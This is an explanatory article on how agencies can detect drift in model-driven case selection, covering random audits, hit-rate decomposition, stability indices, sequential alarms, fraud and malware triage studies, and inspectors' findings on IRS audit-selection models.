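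Tax and benefit checks fall between these cases. In the example of 1,000 random checks, the office would investigate 970 people with correct claims. Some might lose money if they were ill or away and didn't reply. Defenders of random checks can answer that the office already investigated 2,000 people with correct claims, chosen by a rule that nobody had tested. Random selection also spreads the burden evenly, whereas an untested rule may repeatedly select people from the same neighbourhoods or age groups.

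If the office takes the random checks from its existing budget, it may find only slightly fewer errors. Suppose it replaces the 250 lowest-ranked of its 4,000 investigations with random ones. If the hit rate is 15% among the cases it gives up and 3% among the random ones, it finds 30 fewer errors, or 1.5% of its total. With 250 checks, the estimate of missed errors would range from about 900 to 5,100, which is imprecise but much better than no estimate. Combining four years of checks would make the estimate as precise as one from the original 1,000, if the error rate stayed about the same.

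An office can also stop checking once it has its answer. With an ordinary 95% interval, an auditor who looks at the results after every check and stops when they seem decisive will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Ao and colleagues use wider intervals that remain valid however often the auditor looks. In their test on customer-support tickets, the method identified the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by 90%. The test didn't involve benefit cases, and the saving would depend on the quality of the automatic scores. Stopping early would also spare people unnecessary investigations.

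An office could make random checks less harmful to honest people by continuing to pay claimants during the check, accepting late replies without penalty, or starting with records it already holds. But a check that relies only on existing records will miss errors that an interview or bank statement would reveal, so the office would underestimate how many errors its selection rule had missed. It could correct for this by fully investigating a random part of the sample, though those people would then have to go through the ordinary process.

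## Detecting a change in selection over time

A random check sample shows how well a selection rule works in one period. To find selection drift, an auditor has to compare periods. The hit rate alone is a poor basis for that comparison because it can rise in a year when staff did worse on every kind of case.

### Recording every case

The auditor needs a record of every case the agency considered, including those it passed over. For each one, the agency should save the characteristics it knew, the score, the version of the model, the cutoff, and who made the final choice. It has to save these when it makes the decision, because staff may later overwrite them. For selected cases, it should add the hours spent, the opening and closing dates, and the result, and it should record default audits separately from errors that an examiner confirmed.

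In March 2021 the IRS division for large businesses began using a model called the Line Anomaly Recommender to find unusual returns from corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million. Four years later, TIGTA reported that the division had no specific data on the results of audits that came from the model. Unless the division records the source of each audit, nobody can tell whether the model's choices have got better or worse.

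The record should also show what staff did with the model's recommendations. Another IRS model lists the top three issues to examine on an individual's return, and examiners and their managers can add or remove issues. TIGTA suggested comparing the model's list with the issues examiners pursued, and checking how productive the examiners' additions were. This could reveal drift that the model's lists alone would not, such as examiners starting to drop whichever issue took longest.

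### A baseline and groups fixed in advance

An audit compares later periods with a baseline period, which should come before the new target or model whose effect the auditor is testing. A baseline of several years is better than one of a single year because it shows how much selection normally varies.

The auditor also sorts cases into difficulty groups, using only what the agency knew before it selected them, such as the number of income sources on a return or whether one document could settle the matter. Grouping cases by how they turned out can mislead. For example, an office might call a case easy if it closes within 30 days. If staff start to give up on complicated cases after three weeks, those cases move into the easy group and lower its hit rate, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that simple cases had become harder.

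Choosing the groups before looking at the results also guards against chance patterns. An auditor who tries 20 groupings, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about one to show a significant change even if selection has stayed the same.

### A better hit rate from worse work

A hypothetical office selects 1,000 cases a year. A single document can prove its easy cases, and its hard cases need an interview.

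| | Share of selected cases, year 1 | Hit rate, year 1 | Share of selected cases, year 2 | Hit rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Hard | 40% | 40% | 15% | 38% |
| All | 100% | 64% | 100% | 72% |

The overall hit rate rose by 8 points although it fell by 2 points in both groups. To separate the two effects, let w be a group's share of the selected cases and h its hit rate, with 1 and 2 for the years. Then

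change in hit rate = Σ (w₂ − w₁)h₁ + Σ w₂(h₂ − h₁).

The first sum, the effect of the mix, is 0.25 × 80 − 0.25 × 40, or +10 points. The second, the effect of performance within the groups, is 0.85 × (−2) + 0.15 × (−2), or −2 points. The office's whole improvement therefore came from selecting more easy cases. The formula also works for the average money recovered or hours spent per case.

The formula calculates the mix effect from the first year's hit rates, but an auditor could equally use the second year's. The choice makes no difference here because the gap between easy and hard cases was 40 points in both years. If the hit rate for hard cases had fallen to 28% instead, the first method would give a mix effect of +10 points and a performance effect of −3.5, while the second would give +12.5 and −6. When the two methods give different results, an auditor can report both or take the average.

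### The population stability index

The population stability index summarises how far a mix has moved. If p is a group's share in the baseline and q its share now, the index is

Σ (q − p) ln(q/p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the example, it is 0.25 × ln(0.85/0.60) for the easy cases plus −0.25 × ln(0.15/0.40) for the hard ones. That is 0.087 + 0.245, or about 0.33. Most of the total comes from the hard group, because its share fell by more than half.

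Banks use the index to monitor credit scores. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. The change in the example is therefore large by this standard.

These cutoffs are only rules of thumb, because they ignore the number of cases. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly

(number of groups − 1) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

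where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With two groups and 1,000 cases a year, that is 0.002, so 0.33 can't be a coincidence. With ten groups and only 50 cases a year, it is about 0.36, and an office with no drift at all would often appear to have a large change. A very big agency has the opposite problem, since a value of 0.05 could be a real shift affecting thousands of people.

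The index also gives the same value for a shift and its reverse. An office that moved from 85% easy cases to 60% would score 0.33 too, even if its managers had asked for harder cases.

### Comparing the selected with the population

A large index alone doesn't prove selection drift, because easy cases may have become more common. Suppose the office considered 10,000 cases in the first year, half of them easy. It selected 600 of the 5,000 easy cases (12%) and 400 of the 5,000 hard ones (8%), so an easy case was 1.5 times as likely to be chosen. If that ratio stayed the same, the share of easy cases among those selected would depend only on their share of the cases considered.

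| Easy cases in the population, year 2 | Expected share of easy cases among those selected | Actual share | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| 60% | 69% | 85% | 16 points |
| 79% | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

In the top row the population hasn't changed, so the entire shift is selection drift. In the bottom row there is no selection drift, but the mix of selected cases and its stability index are the same as in the top row. An auditor who has records only for the selected cases can't tell the two situations apart.

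### Separating the causes

Even when there is drift, the model may not be the cause. The agency may have retrained the model or changed the cutoff, or staff may have begun to choose differently from the same list. If the agency has kept its old model, the auditor can run it on the new cases and change one thing at a time. The middle row of the table can serve as an example, assuming that staff followed the model's list exactly in the first year.

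| Cases on the list | Share of easy cases | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, year-1 cases | 60% | | |
| Old model, year-2 cases | 69% | 9 points | Population |
| New model, year-2 cases | 78% | 9 points | Model |
| Cases staff opened in year 2 | 85% | 7 points | Staff |

Each list should contain the same number of cases. Otherwise a larger budget, which lets the office go further down the ranking, would look like a change in the model.

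A change in what staff record as a hit is harder to detect. The auditor can mix some old files with new ones, remove the dates and results, and ask the same people to judge them all. This check would have helped in Amsterdam's welfare pilot, where nobody could tell whether the applicants or the investigators' judgments had changed.

### Inputs, scores and outcomes

An agency can monitor the characteristics of its cases, the scores the model gives them, or the results of its checks. The results are the only direct evidence of whether selection still works, but they arrive late and only for the cases the agency checks, whereas characteristics and scores are available immediately for every case.

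Two-sample tests compare inputs or scores from two periods and estimate how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be by chance. For a single number such as a score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two periods in the share of cases below any given value. With 1,000 cases in each period, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough, so a significant result may have no practical importance. To compare many characteristics at once, an auditor can train a model to predict which period a case came from. If its predictions are better than chance on cases left out of training, the two sets of cases differ.

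Testing the scores focuses on changes that affect the ranking, but it can miss others, such as a new type of income that the model ignores or two changes that cancel each other out. Neither testing the inputs nor testing the scores can detect a change in how the inputs relate to unpaid tax. If people find a way to hide income that leaves their returns looking ordinary, the inputs and scores stay the same while the model misses more unpaid tax.

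Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives a short proof that this problem is general. When a model decides some current cases without human review, all the characteristics, scores and outcomes received so far are consistent with every current automatic decision being right, and also with every one being wrong. The agency cannot calculate which is true without assuming some limit on how quickly the risk can change. Fresh random checks shorten the period that this assumption has to cover, but some gap always remains between the latest known outcome and today's decisions.

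### Alarms and repeated looks

Once the measures are in place, an agency can set an alarm for each, with a written rule for responding to it. An agency that tests for change every month at the 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. If it does this for ten groups, it should expect six false alarms a year, and staff will probably learn to ignore them.

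One remedy is to divide a fixed chance of error among all the looks. Deng's method does this by giving look number t a share of

6 ÷ (π²t²),

which adds up to 1 however long the monitoring lasts. If the total allowance is 5%, the first look gets about 3%, the second 0.8%, and the twelfth only 0.02%. Later looks therefore need much stronger evidence, although they usually have more data to supply it.

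Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed sequential tests for outcomes. They use limits that remain valid no matter how often anyone looks, like the intervals that Ao and colleagues used to decide when to stop checking. The alarm goes off when

lower limit of the current error rate > upper limit of the baseline error rate + tolerance.

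In the example office, an easy case without a hit could count as an error. If the upper limit for the baseline error rate were 22% and the tolerance 5 percentage points, the alarm would go off once the lower limit for new cases passed 27%. The tolerance lets the office ignore shifts that do little harm, which two-sample tests don't allow.

An alarm like this on the office's overall results would never have gone off, because the share of selected cases without a hit fell from 36% to 28%, which looks like an improvement. The office needs one alarm for results within each difficulty group and another that compares the mix of selected cases with the mix in the population.

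### Late outcomes and small groups

Because audits that result in no change tend to close early, an auditor should compare groups of cases at the same age. The auditor can also calculate limits for the final hit rate. If an office opened 1,000 cases and has closed 700, with 500 hits, its final hit rate must be between 50% and 80%. That range is too wide to justify an alarm, but it shows managers that the rate so far, 71%, is not settled. Closing even this share of cases can take a long time when they are complicated. According to TIGTA, the large-business audits that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average.

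Small groups limit what any alarm can detect. In the worked example, the share of easy cases rose by 25 points with a margin of error of about 4, so the mix clearly changed. The 2-point falls in performance could both easily be chance, because the margin is about 4 points for easy cases and 9 for hard ones. The office would need about 9,300 hard cases in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 40% to 38%.

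Drift makes this worse, because an office that selects fewer hard cases also collects less evidence about them. In the example, the number of hard cases fell from 400 in the first year to 150 in the second. An auditor can combine several years, merge similar groups or deliberately check more hard cases. Merging groups requires no extra checks, but it can hide the shift the auditor is looking for.

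Herzog and colleagues, whose work on malware appears below, measure gradual decline with the Theil–Sen slope, which suits noisy monthly figures. It is the median of the slopes between every pair of months. If the hit rate in four successive months is 80%, 79%, 70% and 77%, the six slopes are −9, −5, −1, −1, −1 and +7 points a month. Their median is −1, which the drop to 70% hardly affects.

### Populations that respond to selection

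Sometimes an agency's own choices change the population. If people learn that the agency checks a certain claim closely, fewer may make false claims, and its hit rate will fall because the checks worked. An alarm based on the hit rate might then lead managers to abandon a useful rule.

Random checks in both periods provide an estimate of the error rate among all claims, which can be compared with the hit rate. Suppose that 10% of all claims contain an error in the first year and the office's hit rate is 50%, five times the population rate. In the second year, 5% of claims contain an error and the hit rate is 30%, six times the population rate. The hit rate fell because errors became less common, but selection became more accurate relative to chance.

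These figures don't prove that the checks changed people's behaviour, since a simpler form might have had the same effect. To test this, the agency could keep the old rule in randomly chosen areas. If errors fall equally under both rules, the new rule probably isn't the reason. The comparison is less useful when people in one area hear about checks in another, or when a feedback loop has already shaped both rules.

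### Fresh audits in fraud detection

Deng tested how much recent evidence a payment company would need before letting a model make decisions alone. The model approves transactions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to staff. Staff also check a random share of all transactions. Once the outcomes of these checks arrive, the method allows automatic decisions in a range of scores only if

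upper limit of the error rate + (allowed change per period × average age of the evidence) ≤ maximum acceptable error rate.

Relying on old evidence therefore uses up part of the acceptable error. With a 2% error limit and no errors found, an office that wants 95% confidence from a single test needs 149 checks if it makes no allowance for the age of the evidence. It needs 299 if the allowance uses up half the limit.

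Deng ran the method on three public datasets in time order. Each period was one day for online payments, one hour for card payments and one of the dataset's own time steps for Bitcoin transactions, so the columns below aren't directly comparable.

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share checked at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Maximum fraud among approved transactions | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
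| Decided automatically, no allowance for change | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Total share that staff reviewed, no allowance for change | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Decided automatically, allowance of 1% of the limit per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| Decided automatically, allowance of 5% of the limit per period | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |

The results with no allowance look good, but they assume that the risk hasn't risen since the checks. In one decision about online payments, staff had results from 6,643 random checks, which were about 15 days old on average and included 85 errors. The upper limit was 1.906%, just under the 2% maximum, so the model could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 transactions. The remaining margin was 0.094 percentage points, or only about 0.006 points a day over 15 days. If the company had allowed for a faster rise, it could not have automated that whole range of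 scores. Of the approved transactions, 1.48% turned out to be fraudulent.

Raising the random check rate can reduce the share of transactions that staff review. For online payments whose outcomes arrived after three days, staff reviewed 27.0% of transactions at a 5% check rate and 23.2% at 10%, because the extra evidence allowed more automatic approvals. At a 30% rate, the checks themselves raised the total to 37.6%. For card payments with a 10% check rate, delaying outcomes by seven hours reduced how often the method could authorise automatic decisions from 25.4% of the time to 2.9%.

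A simpler policy, which set its thresholds once from earlier checks and kept them, performed surprisingly well. For card payments, staff had to review only 29.1% of transactions under this policy, compared with 46.0% under Deng's method, and fraud among the approved transactions was still far below the limit. There is therefore little sign in these datasets that fresh evidence made decisions safer. Fresh evidence would matter more if the risk rose suddenly. In a separate simulation, Deng found that ignoring a real rise could make the method approve an unsafe range almost every time.

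The error limit also counts transactions rather than money. Among approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions. Deng simulated the random checks and the delays, so the workload figures show what is statistically possible and may differ from what a real fraud team would achieve.

### Malware triage

Security companies must also choose which new apps their analysts examine. Many rely on a model's uncertainty, assuming that it will be least confident about the apps it gets wrong. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested this assumption on Android apps over 30 months ending in December 2024. It compared ten classifiers and four versions of a system that rejects doubtful predictions. Each month, the classifiers learned from 50 to 400 apps that were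 chosen by uncertainty and that analysts would have labelled.

The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of all malicious apps found. F1 declined over time, as measured by its Theil–Sen slope, for every method, at every labelling budget and in every repetition. The method with the highest F1 was never the one whose confidence best identified its own errors. For most classifiers, setting aside the least confident predictions lowered F1 on the rest.

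One method, CADE, treats an app as doubtful if it lies far from the examples the model has learned. Herzog and colleagues found that its errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical, so an analyst who examined only the unusual ones would have missed many of them. A tax or benefit office that used unusual inputs as its only sign of drift could have the same problem, which is a reason to check some ordinary-looking cases too.

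The decline was severe in the main dataset, mild in a second and absent in two others, although the methods ranked similarly across the datasets on the quality of their confidence estimates. The speed of drift therefore seems to depend heavily on the data, so an agency can't base its retraining schedule on someone else's experiment. Malware authors, unlike most benefit claimants, also try to evade detection.

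### Monitoring rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the main federal rule is Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. According to TIGTA's summary of the office's guidance, agencies should keep testing how their models perform in real conditions. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reports that agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including a written assessment of the system's purpose, data quality and likely effects. Agencies must safely stop using AI that does not meet these requirements.

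In earlier guidance, which TIGTA also cites, GAO advises agencies to decide in advance how much model drift they will accept and to consider retraining a model that goes beyond that range. Model drift here means a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and its predictions. Selection drift is broader because it can also occur when staff use the same predictions differently.

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and the organisations that use these systems to monitor them. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Tax is less clearly covered, because the Act's preamble says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law-enforcement systems. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August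 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefit systems, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

### What inspectors found at the IRS

According to TIGTA's May 2025 report, the IRS tested its audit-selection models before introducing them. It ran pilots with random samples and control groups for its models of individual returns, and tried models on past audit results. But it had no adequate process for checking whether the models, once in use, worked better than the methods they replaced. For its individual-return model, the IRS estimated that moving 14 employees from sorting returns to examining them could produce $26.1 million a year in extra tax assessments. That benefit comes from saving staff time,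 and would be the same even if the model chose issues no better than those employees had.

TIGTA recommended a plan to measure the models' results and correct any drift. The IRS agreed and accepted that it could do more, again subject to staffing and Treasury guidance. Its AI governance policy now calls for a process to track, monitor and evaluate each use of AI, with independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

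An agency can only monitor systems it knows it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that the IRS's internal list had grown from 10 uses of AI in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Some of this growth was late reporting, since 43 of the uses had begun before August 2022 but weren't added until 2023 or later. Other uses, including several tools for building criminal cases, were missing from the list altogether. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency, so an auditor has no stated aim to measure their results against. GAO also found that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the whole agency.

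In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five high-impact systems that the IRS was using to help choose its work. According to ExecutiveGov, two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments based on older rules. Four of the five had no record of how staff had tested data quality. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* adds that IRS staff told the inspectors they had checked the data, but managers had not made it a priority to standardise or document the checks.

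Without a record of the original tests, a later auditor has no baseline and can't repeat them to see what has changed, though missing documents don't prove that the data were bad or that selection had drifted. The IRS told TIGTA that it had introduced standard data-quality checks in July 2026 and would finish the impact assessments by November, seven months after the deadline. It was still using the systems, so the instruction to stop using AI that doesn't meet the requirements seems to have had little immediate effect. IRS managers said in July that they were still waiting for the Treasury's guidance on how to apply the memorandum.

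Staff cuts will make drift harder to detect. GAO reports that the IRS's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports that officials also warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training models. One official said the IRS might shelve an audit-selection model because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits also make monitoring less precise. If the IRS completed half as many audits of a given type, the margin of error on their hit rate would grow by about 41%.
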